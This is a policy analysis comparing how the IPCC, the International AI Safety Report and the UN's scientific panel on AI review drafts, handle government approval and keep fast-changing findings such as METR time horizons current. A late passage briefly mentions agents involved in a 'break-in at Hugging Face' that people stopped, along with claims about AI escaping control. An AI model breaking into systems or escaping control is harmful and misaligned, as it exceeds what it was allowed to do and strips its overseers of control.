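Experts who have argued over a text for months often stop noticing its mistakes. Outside reviewers are reading it for the first time, and some know a particular subject better than anyone on the panel. They can help only if the authors act on good comments, and one of the IPCC's best-known errors stayed in the report because the authors failed to do so.

### An IPCC chapter under review

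IPCC authors send the first full draft of a chapter to outside experts. The IPCC accepts everyone who registers as a reviewer unless they cannot show any relevant qualification, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. The authors then revise the chapter and send a second draft to experts and governments, together with a draft of the summary for policymakers. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary before they meet to approve it line by line.

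IPCC authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, explaining what they changed or why they changed nothing. Each chapter also has at least two review editors, scientists who do not write the chapter but check that its authors have properly considered all substantive comments and described any real controversies. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes both drafts, the comments and the answers (IPCC, 2024).

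For its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC received 78,007 comments from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, or more than 300 comments for each of the volume's 234 authors. In a survey by the IPCC (2023), the authors complained of outdated tools that made them merge spreadsheets and sometimes led them to answer the same comment twice. Review is also slow. According to the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working Group II contribution*, experts had eight weeks to comment on each draft of the next volume, on the impacts of climate change. Almost a year passed between the two reviews, partly because of the pandemic.

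Most comments are useful. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) studied the reviews of two earlier IPCC assessments, mainly the volumes on impacts, in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*. In the four chapters they examined closely, about 70% of comments dealt with the science, the references or policy relevance. The rest were mostly about style or typing errors. But reviewers paid more attention to the start of a chapter than the end. The first quarter received 35% of the comments on average, and the last quarter only 18%.

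Reviewers also came mainly from rich countries. Palutikof and colleagues found that at least 80% were from developed countries in every volume for which they could count reviewers separately. The first draft of a chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments, and IPCC staff wrote almost half of them.

Palutikof and colleagues still judged the process fit for purpose. But several of them had helped run IPCC assessments, and they analysed the reviewers' comments, not how well the authors responded to them.

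### The claim about Himalayan glaciers

In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a report by WWF, an environmental group, which had taken the date from a magazine article. The IPCC's next sentence contradicted the claim, forecasting that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas seem to come from a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. Elsewhere in the same section, the IPCC gave the area of the Himalayan glaciers as three million hectares, or only 30,000 square kilometres.

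Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments, two of them on this claim. David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University, noticed the contradiction and wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." In their note on this comment, the authors admitted that they had missed it. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim was true of the large Karakoram glaciers, some of which seemed to be growing, and named papers with the evidence. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version.

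An IPCC staff member also pointed out that the section had only one reference, and the authors added more. India's government called the draft summary's version "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it or delete it. The authors shortened that part of the summary, and the final version did not include the 2035 date, but they left the date in the chapter.

The error became a scandal in early 2010, and the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council could trace what had happened because the IPCC had published the comments and answers. It blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so. It also found that the authors had not properly evaluated the WWF report.

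The reviewers could also have done better, since none of them said plainly that 2035 was wrong. Many of the glacier specialists who would have known this were working on the physical science volume. But the comments gave the authors ample reason to check WWF's evidence. The review editors did not insist that they check it, and having more reviewers would not have fixed that failure.

The council recommended in 2010 that review editors use their full authority. Under its proposal, the editors would list the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer these in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments and not reply to comments about typing errors. The council also wanted stricter rules on grey literature. It noted that the review was not truly independent, because the co-chairs responsible for each volume also chose its review editors.

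The IPCC adopted some of this advice but still requires a written answer to every comment. It has since asked review editors of the physical science volume to report sections that receive too little attention. It also has a procedure for errors that readers find after publication, and records its responses and corrections in a spreadsheet available with the report.

### Review of the two AI assessments

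The Safety Report drew on advice from many outsiders. As far as its published account shows, the UN Panel relied on its own members for the *Preliminary Report*.

| | IPCC physical science volume, 2021 | Safety Report, 2026 | *Preliminary Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 1,891 experts and 47 governments | Subject specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | None named |
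| Rounds of outside review | Two for chapters, then a government round for the summary | Two | None described |
| Check on the authors' answers | Review editors | The chair oversees the whole report | None described |
| What outsiders can see | Reviewers' names, drafts, comments and answers | Names of reviewers and reviewing organisations | Nothing about outside review |

For the Safety Report, specialists outside the writing team read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society and research organisations. Bengio and colleagues also thank about 70 informal reviewers. Planning ended in July 2025 and the report appeared in February 2026, so two rounds of review can fit into an annual schedule.

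The reviewers were not all independent of the writers. Five of the 30 organisations also employed someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Reviewers from these organisations may still have criticised the draft freely, but readers cannot check, because Bengio and colleagues do not appear to have published the reviewers' comments or their own replies. For the same reason, readers cannot find out whether OpenAI, one of the 18 companies, asked for changes to passages about its own models.

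Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about three months, mostly online. They could read one another's drafts, and some may have consulted outside experts informally. But the Panel describes "wider consultation with external experts" as a step that would follow the report.

Some of the report's mistakes are the kind that outside reviewers often catch. Two of its references on healthcare in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one address must be wrong. The Panel also wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved several AI-based digital assistants for mental health, and that over half of American psychologists use them. It cited a psychiatrists' association for the approval and an FDA meeting paper for the figure on psychologists. Someone appears to have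 swapped the two references. A reviewer might also have asked whether that many psychologists use the approved assistants or just AI of some kind. These are small faults in a report with 386 references, but the glacier claim also needed someone to check it against its source.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has promised "structured consultations" and close engagement with scientists for the 2027 report. It does not appear to have published a date for a review, a call for reviewers or a rule on answering their comments. In its FAQ, the panel promises more information on its website about how outsiders can take part.

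Governments had received more specific proposals before they created the Panel. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a Swedish research group led by Virginia Dignum, suggested a separate scientific advisory board to oversee the Panel and organise peer review. The General Assembly did not adopt this. Tucker and colleagues have asked for the Panel to publish its responses to expert feedback, but it would first need a way to collect that feedback.

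### Open or invited reviewers

An open call for reviewers can reach people the panel doesn't know, and makes it harder for authors to pick sympathetic reviewers. But it attracts people who want to promote their own papers or overwhelm the authors with objections. Some reviewers of the latest IPCC assessment put forward blogs, personal "audits" and other self-published work that had not been peer reviewed. With current AI tools, a lobby group could produce thousands of plausible comments in an afternoon. Requiring reviewers to give their names and support each objection with evidence would discourage this, though it would not stop a determined group.

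Open calls alone also don't produce a balanced group. Palutikof and colleagues found that the IPCC volume on cutting emissions had 61 Dutch reviewers when one of its co-chairs was Dutch, and 21 in the next assessment. German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair. Personal contacts evidently matter a lot, so a panel should use its members' contacts in countries that send few reviewers. It could also recruit groups of young researchers. When such groups reviewed IPCC drafts, PhD students were as capable as more senior academics.

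An AI panel would probably do best to combine an open call for reviewers with invitations to two or three specialists for each main finding. The invitations ensure that someone reads the end of the chapter on education as carefully as the start of the chapter on frontier models.

### Companies as reviewers

Companies should review what a panel writes about their products, because they often know facts that nobody else does. If the UN Panel wrote that a model was publicly available when its developer had restricted access, the developer could quickly correct the mistake. The developer might also call a passage on the model's dangers "alarmist", but that would be an opinion, and the developer has a financial interest in how the model is described.

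A panel can separate fact-checking by companies from their comments on its conclusions by sending each company only the passages about its own products and asking for factual corrections with evidence. Company reviewers who want to comment on the conclusions could do so in the general review, under their employer's name. The panel should also ask an independent evaluator to read the same passages, since a company has little reason to point out errors in its favor.

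A company will sometimes dispute a finding but refuse to make its evidence public. The authors could then write that the company disagrees but has not provided evidence that others can check. This is fairer than ignoring the objection, and it gives the company a reason to release the evidence.

### Confidential drafts

The IPCC lets reviewers see a draft only if they agree not to cite, quote or distribute it, because drafts are unfinished and may contain errors. The rule is hard to enforce with so many reviewers, and in 2012 one of them posted a full draft of the physical science volume online.

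The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative proposed that the UN Panel's working groups publish their reports as preliminary drafts and finalise them after consulting a central expert committee. An advisory council could then review the Panel's annual report and add footnotes. A public draft lets anyone point out a mistake and removes the suspicion that reviewers with privileged access shaped the text. But journalists would report its claims immediately, and few readers would notice a later correction.

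The UN Panel did something close to this when it published the *Preliminary Report* before consulting widely. Governments were discussing the report in Geneva five days later, long before any consultation could improve it. If governments will use a report straight away, it is safer to review the draft confidentially and then publish both the draft and the comments. The published versions should leave out any details that would help someone carry out an attack.

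### Who can overrule a comment

IPCC authors can reject any comment if they explain why. Review editors can press them to reconsider but do not write the text. For the Safety Report, the writers and chair decide which comments to use, and no separate editor checks their decisions.

Authors need the power to reject comments because reviewers contradict one another and are sometimes wrong. If review editors could dictate the wording, they would become authors whom the General Assembly had not appointed. But review editors need more power than they had in the glacier case. On the UN Panel's report, a review editor could be allowed to hold back a sentence until its authors had answered a serious objection and produced the source. If the authors and the reviewer still disagreed, the editor could require the text to mention the dispute.

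Someone other than the authors should choose these editors. The InterAcademy Council suggested that an international scientific body could oversee IPCC reviews, and a similar body could appoint one editor for each of the UN Panel's seven domains. The Panel could invite a body to make these appointments without a new resolution, as long as the editors advised on procedure and left the findings to the Panel's members.

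### The NeurIPS proposal

Authors learn from review what individual specialists think of a draft, but not how many researchers share each view. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS find this out. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in person in 2024. Bommasani, who helped write the Safety Report, argues that no existing body builds consensus among AI researchers on questions that matter for policy.

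Under the proposal, a standing group of researchers would work on disputed questions throughout the year. The conference would have a special track for papers that survey researchers' opinions or analyse conflicting evidence. It would also hold debates, with surveys before and after the event to measure agreement. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good basis for regulating it.

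These are proposed pilots, and nobody has yet shown they would produce a consensus governments could use. Language technology researchers surveyed their own field in 2022, so at least the surveying is practical. The UN Panel could ask NeurIPS attendees whether they agree with a few of its technical findings and publish the results. It should not ask them to settle questions about jobs or schools, which few of them study. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry.

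NeurIPS has also run its reviews on OpenReview for years. Reviewers post comments on the website and authors reply, which would suit a panel better than the IPCC's spreadsheets. In 2014 the conference tested how consistent its reviewers were by having two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. This result is a good reason to have more than one specialist check each important finding, although deciding whether to accept a paper is different from looking for errors in a report.

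### A review that fits into a year

The UN Panel's next report is due before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. A full cycle ending in May could run like this:

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| June | The panel publishes its review rules and opens registration, and an outside body appoints the review editors |
| July to October | Working groups search for evidence and write their chapters |
| November | Invited specialists and members of other groups read each chapter |
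| December | Authors revise the chapters and combine them into one draft |
| January | Registered experts and governments review the draft for four weeks, while companies check facts about their products |
| February | Review editors list the main issues, and authors answer them and revise the text |
| March | Review editors check the answers, and the panel agrees the final text |
| April | Translators finish their work, and the panel publishes the report with the draft, comments and answers |
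| May | The co-chairs present the report to governments |

To fit this calendar, the Panel would have to drop the IPCC's second full review and its separate government round on the summary. It would also halve the eight-week review period and stop answering comments about typing errors. The IPCC already uses a shorter procedure for its Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the main volumes. Experts and governments review that report together in a single round, and the last such review drew 6,841 comments.

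The UN Panel could probably handle the work of answering review comments. The second draft of the IPCC's physical science volume received about 21 comments for each page of the final report. At that rate, a 60-page AI report would receive about 1,300, but short, prominent texts attract more. Governments alone sent 3,158 comments on the final draft of the IPCC volume's summary, which is about 30 pages long. At that rate, the AI report would receive about 6,300, or nearly 160 for each Panel member. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take a member about 40 hours. That is a lot of unpaid work for February, but staff could sort the comments and combine duplicates.

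The main drawback of the shorter procedure is that no outsider would review the changes authors make in February, and authors could introduce new errors while correcting old ones. Review editors could reduce this risk by sending heavily revised passages back to the reviewers who criticised them and giving them a week to reply. Four weeks is also short for reviewers with heavy teaching loads or little English, so the panel should announce the dates in June and accept comments in all six UN languages. Thematic briefs, which receive less scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, would need an even faster procedure.

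The UN Panel no longer has time to follow the whole calendar for its 2027 report. If it has a complete draft by January, it can still hold the four-week review. Otherwise, it could send invited specialists its main findings in February, with the sources for each, and ask them to check that the sources support the findings.

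## Whether governments should approve the text

A government that reviews a draft can ask for changes, but the authors can refuse. The IPCC's member governments have much more power over its summaries for policymakers, because they must approve every sentence. The UN Panel's founding resolution gives governments no such power. Many of them had wanted the Panel to follow the IPCC more closely, and they could raise the question again in the General Assembly's 2027 review.

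### How the IPCC approves a summary

After scientists finish an IPCC volume, delegates from the panel's member governments meet to review the draft summary. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who studied how these summaries change, report that delegates discuss every sentence with the scientist authors present and settle it by consensus. Governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*, a book chapter on the process. A ministry with a team of climate specialists can handle such short notice much better than a single delegate can.

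Suppose a draft summary contains the sentence "Emissions have risen in most middle-income countries", and a delegate asks to change "most" to "some". If the underlying chapter shows a rise in 80 of 100 such countries, the authors can refuse. Governments approve the summary, but experts remain responsible for the integrity of the scientific conclusions, as Oweke explained in the Council on Foreign Relations article. The delegate may then ask to drop the sentence. The authors are in a weaker position to refuse this, because the rest of the summary would still be true without the sentence, and governments must agree to keep it.

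Under the IPCC's principles, governments must make every effort to reach consensus on a text. If they fail, the objectors explain their view and can have it recorded. Scientific disagreements go into the document where appropriate, and policy disagreements go into the record of the meeting. IPCC rules also require authors to record scientifically valid views that cannot be reconciled with the consensus, according to the panel's chair (Skea, 2025). In principle, then, a single government that refuses to agree cannot block a summary. But tired delegates have a reason to delete a disputed sentence rather than record an objection, because an objection shows everyone that governments disagreed and a deletion leaves no trace in the summary.

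Governments discuss the summary line by line but accept the full report as a whole, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC (2024)). After that, apart from minor editorial corrections, the chapters can change only to make them consistent with the approved summary. The IPCC must list those changes in writing, so readers can see where the negotiated summary has altered the report.

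### What approval does to the content

In 2014 governments approved the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions only after removing material on emissions by country income group. Such material is sensitive because it affects negotiations over who should cut emissions. If emissions are growing fastest in middle-income countries, richer governments can use that to support their position, while a country just above an income threshold may object to being grouped with much wealthier ones. Ministers who read only the summary had less information about a question they were negotiating, even though every remaining sentence could still be true.

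The IPCC's leaders long presented approval as free of political interference. John Houghton, a former leader, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary "for political or ideological reasons". *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter that quotes him, reports that social scientists have increasingly challenged this view. In 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. EcoWatch relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet allowed to watch, so outsiders have few ways to check what happened.

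Mach and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made summaries longer, so deletion is not the typical result. Some additions probably help, because delegates are among the summary's intended readers and can ask the scientists on the spot to explain any sentence they cannot follow. But additions can also obscure a finding with qualifications, so length alone does not show whether a summary improved.

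Pouget and colleagues think the danger of dilution is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. This matters for AI because an author who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% has much less evidence to point to than one who reports a measured temperature. A delegate who wants "low" in place of "10%" is therefore harder to refute.

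### How approval commits governments

The benefit of these compromises is that governments find it hard to disown the result. Once they approve a summary, others generally expect them not to question its statements in other international talks, particularly the UN climate negotiations, according to *Governmental approval*. Mach and colleagues call this joint ownership by scientists and governments. A negotiator who wants to dispute a finding has to explain why her government agreed to it word by word.

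Pouget and colleagues argue that the process of building consensus is also valuable in itself, because the officials involved go on to work on other negotiations and domestic policy. Officials who spend a week questioning a report's authors probably understand it better than those who only receive a copy.

This commitment matters more when governments are negotiating something. Climate talks involve treaties, national targets and money, so it helps if nobody reopens the science. Governments negotiate nothing binding in the Global Dialogue on AI, so approving the UN Panel's text would achieve less than approving the IPCC's does. The uncertainty of the subject would also give them more room to weaken the text.

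### The dispute over the next IPCC reports

Governments can also delay an assessment without changing its text. Since 2024, the IPCC's members have disagreed about when to publish its next three main reports, on physical science, impacts and cutting emissions. Some want all three published in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028, while others want at least one published later. The October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and emissions after the stocktake.

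*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules that delegates considered in Addis Ababa. Two would publish all three reports between April and October 2028. A third would move the report on cutting emissions to February 2029, and the slowest would move the impacts report to April 2029 and the emissions report to July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so only the physical science report would be ready for it under any of the four. The disagreement is therefore about whether the other two reports should be available to the ministers who conclude the stocktake.

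Supporters of a slower schedule have a reasonable case. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years on the fastest schedules. Some governments also want more time to review drafts (IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*). But governments agreed the previous two schedules "with little difficulty", and a former IPCC author called the resistance a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science in policy decisions (Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*). A shortage of reviewers is a believable reason for Kenya to want more time, but less so for Saudi Arabia, a wealthy oil exporter.

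The quarrel spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one schedule. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have used the money it already had. After three days of online talks in December, governments agreed a partial budget that Skea called a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on that session, 2026). They postponed the decision on the schedule again, to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Skea had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule will get one without having persuaded the others.

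The December session also showed that giving every government a seat does not guarantee equal participation. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and time differences would make an online meeting difficult for them. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

The UN Panel is better protected from this kind of delay because its founding resolution requires a report every year and governments do not have to agree on the date in a plenary. A lack of money could still delay its reports, since the panel depends on voluntary contributions.

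### What governments asked for in 2025

The UN Panel's independence from governments was contentious when the General Assembly negotiated the Panel. Oweke, who is not a neutral witness as a former negotiator for the developing countries' bloc, writes that the bloc wanted only a "tenuous link" to governments and a larger role in nominating experts, while the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

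The bloc began with a much larger demand. On 19 February 2025, the Group of 77 and China asked for a model "akin to the IPCC" (Group of 77, 2025). Government representatives would form a plenary, and member states would elect a bureau, the small group that runs such a body between meetings. Only the contributors to the working groups would be independent experts. The Group of 77 repeated the request in March and "strongly" rejected a selection committee. Neither statement explicitly asked for line-by-line approval, but a plenary modelled on the IPCC's could well have claimed that power.

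Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, had proposed the selection committee in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which did not include a plenary. Their May draft moved partway towards the bloc's position by proposing a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input. The plenary would also have elected half of a 20-member committee to appoint the experts, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN General Assembly's June draft dropped the plenary and gave governments one session a year to express their views. The final resolution allows up to two sessions a year.

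Oweke's "tenuous link" therefore describes the later negotiations better than the beginning. The bloc also partly recovered its position on nominations. The UN General Assembly's July draft had dropped a clause giving "due consideration" to candidates that governments put forward, but the final text restored it. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on its core priorities, including participation in nominations and "a strong intergovernmental framework".

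The public record supports the other half of Oweke's account less fully. When the resolution was adopted, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed that the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence (United Nations). Britain later called trust in that independence essential to the Panel's legitimacy (Digital Watch). Both positions are compatible with opposing every channel of influence, but neither government expressed such opposition in these statements, and both accepted a resolution that contains two modest channels. Oweke may be describing what diplomats said in closed meetings.

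Governments may also influence which subjects the UN Panel chooses, even if they have no control over its text. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" (Digital Watch). The brief that the Panel announced in November is on capacity-building, but the founding resolution also stresses that subject, so China's request may have made no difference.

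### A council of 40 states

The proposal by Morse and colleagues for a committee of independent experts also included a middle course on approval. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would consider the committee's annual report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus. The idea draws on the nuclear and civil aviation agencies, where councils of about the same size oversee technical work.

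A two-thirds rule among 40 states would require 27 to agree to change a sentence, so 14 could block the change. One government could not remove a finding it disliked. For example, if the report stated that two countries control most of the world's AI computing power, the United States could add a footnote, but it could delete the sentence only if 26 other states agreed.

The Assembly's distribution of seats determines who could find that many allies. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each region and filling the rest by general election, with an expectation that the leading AI countries would be included. The table shows two simpler distributions. In the first, the 134 countries in Oweke's bloc and the other 59 UN members receive seats in proportion to their numbers. In the second, each of the UN's five regional groups receives eight seats.

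| Distribution of seats | Coalition | Seats | Could change a sentence (27 votes)? | Could block a change (14 votes)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Group of 77 and China | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional | All other states | 12 | No | No |
| Eight per region | Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | No | Yes |
| Eight per region | Western and Eastern European groups | 16 | No | Yes |

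With proportional seats, a united Group of 77 could rewrite any sentence, and the remaining states could protect the experts' text only if two of the group's members defected. With equal regional seats, neither side could change anything without help from the other, which would protect the text much better. In practice, neither coalition would vote as one on most questions. China and a small island state have little in common on computing power, and Japan and South Korea would sit with the Asia-Pacific group.

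Fourteen states could also withhold approval from the whole report. This power is more dangerous than blocking an amendment, because they could threaten to reject the report unless a particular paragraph was weakened. Morse and colleagues do not explain whether the experts could publish a report that failed. The thresholds would be lower if the council counted only the states that voted. With ten absent, 20 states could change a sentence and 11 could block the report.

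The IPCC's rules and this proposal protect against different abuses. In the IPCC, one government can delay a true sentence, although the authors can refuse to include a false one. On the council, one government could do little alone, but 27 could overrule the experts on a matter of fact. Morse and colleagues defend some political intervention because governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have supported. That is plausible, but their support would be worth less if readers suspected that a vote had decided the report's findings.

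Three changes would fix most of these problems. The council could allow only amendments that the experts confirm are consistent with the evidence, and the experts could publish their own version if approval failed. All 193 member states should also have the right to add a footnote, since the proposal would leave 153 of them without that right.

### Approval, comment or no role

The main options are to let governments approve the text, to let them comment without a veto, or to give them no part in it.

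| | Approval | Comment without a veto | No role in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Every government can defend its interests, but large delegations do so more effectively | Every government gets a hearing, provided the authors must answer | Depends on who the experts are and whom they consult |
| Accuracy | Authors can refuse false wording but may lose true findings | Officials can correct errors, and authors can reject pressure | No political bargaining, but no corrections from officials either |
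| Speed | Slowest, with a risk of deadlock | Adds some weeks for comments and replies | Fastest |
| Use of the findings | Governments find the text hard to disown | Governments know the text but can still reject it | Governments can easily ignore the text |

Government approval is the option most likely to get the text used, but it is also the slowest. A week of negotiation would fit into an annual calendar, but IPCC meetings do not reliably end on time. One plenary in the current cycle finished more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees Working Group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. A deadlock would harm the UN Panel more than it harms the IPCC, because the Panel's evidence goes out of date within months.

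Consensus approval would be a particular problem for the UN Panel, because the United States voted against its membership and called it an overreach. A government that objects to a panel's work should not be able to hold up its text. But a text approved without the United States would lack the support of the country that produces most notable AI models.

The UN Panel's current arrangement is close to the third option. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views, but the resolution does not give governments a chance to comment on a draft. The chair of the first briefing called it the start of "a continuing conversation" (United Nations). Governments could contribute more to that conversation if they had a draft to read.

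Letting governments comment without a veto is the best of the three options for now. Governments would take part in the same review as outside experts and get written answers to their comments. A government that still disagreed could add a short footnote under its own name, as Ireland did in the interim Safety Report. Readers would see the objection alongside the finding, and the experts writing the assessment would keep control of its wording. However, governments could still ignore the result.

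They could make up for some of that in a separate document. The co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue already have to seek "common understandings" among governments, and these could include a list of the Panel's findings that governments accept. Negotiators might leave out awkward findings, but the Panel's report would still contain them, and anyone could compare the two. If governments later negotiate a binding agreement on AI, line-by-line approval of such a list would become much more valuable, because it would stop them from disputing the science again whenever the talks became difficult.

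## How findings are kept current

An assessment's findings begin to age when its authors stop reading new evidence, and findings about AI age unusually fast. A year-old figure for one of the best-known measures of AI ability may be wrong by a factor of ten. Both AI assessments therefore publish short reports between their main ones. Governments get these sooner, but fewer people have checked them.

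### The arithmetic of delay

METR rates AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, a report that is *t* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, the length doubles three times in a year, so the true figure is eight times the one in a year-old report.

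The table gives the factor by which an old figure would be too low. It uses both ends of the UN Panel's range, four and seven months, and METR's newer estimate of about 3.6 months from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
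| 10 months | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 10 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 102 | 64 | 11 |

The *Preliminary Report* and the second Global Dialogue are ten months apart. But a figure's age is measured from the date of its evidence, which always predates publication. The second Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so a minister who reads it today is learning about AI systems that are at least a year old.

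The first Safety Report was out of date by the time the UK government published it in January 2025. Its writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's. Bengio added a note at the front, admitting that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained abilities since the writers finished. The note was quick to write and probably the most useful correction available, since redoing the risk chapters would have delayed the report and made it more out of date.

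Doubling times go out of date too. A reader who adjusted a year-old figure using the seven-month doubling time would multiply it by 3.3. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, the result would still be too low by a factor of three. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

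The measurements are uncertain as well, though less so for the trend than for any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% error either way would mean that time horizons grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 in a year. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the estimates for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 20 hours might really be as low as 9 or as high as 46. This would barely affect the trend, because every model's estimate would rise or fall together. The check could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

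The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. METR's estimate for the best models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. Over those 20 months, a doubling time of seven months predicts growth to 7 hours, four months predicts 32 hours, and 3.6 months predicts 47 hours. METR added harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the slow end of the UN Panel's range fits the increase badly.

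### Which findings age fast

Few findings go out of date as quickly as this one. METR's measure has no upper limit, whereas a test score can't exceed 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best models' scores rose from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. A score like that can rise fivefold only once or twice before the test is too easy to measure further progress and a panel has to find a new one.

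Abilities that nobody can score automatically seem to improve more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Readers may well apply the tenfold factor to such work, which would be a mistake. The UN Panel limited its claim to "certain software tasks", but a news story by Le Poidevin reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months.

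Claims about what AI cannot do can become false overnight. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control and leave no clear way to regain it. The break-in at Hugging Face did not disprove this, because people stopped the agents, but governments would benefit from knowing whether Bengio and colleagues still stand by the claim.

Findings about society change more slowly, partly because the data arrive slowly. In October 2025 the Safety Report found limited effects on jobs and wages overall. In February 2026 it still found no effect on total employment, but reported some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. Such findings can also go out of date without becoming wrong. The results of a trial of a diagnostic tool still hold for the model the doctors used, even if every hospital has since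 switched to another.

Findings about who controls AI probably stay current longest. China has 15% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, a fifth of the American share, and that gap will change slowly because data centres take years to build.

### Annual reports, updates, briefs and living reviews

Assessors have several ways to publish between full reports. Medicine has gone furthest, with living reviews that researchers revise as new studies appear.

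| Tool | Interval | Trigger | Evidence cut-off | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's annual report | A year | The Global Dialogue | No date apparent in the *Preliminary Report* | No outside review described so far |
| Safety Report | 13 months between the first two editions | Mainly the series of AI summits | December 2025 for the second edition | Two rounds, with long lists of named reviewers |
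| Key Updates to the Safety Report | Nine months after the first edition, then six weeks | Important changes since the last edition | No general date in either introduction | Government nominees, plus a few named commenters |
| UN Panel's thematic briefs | None fixed | A subject or event the Panel considers important | No date on the first brief's web page | None described for the first brief |
| Living reviews in medicine | New searches often monthly, new versions as needed | A study that could change the conclusion | Date of the latest search | Peer review at the start and for major changes |

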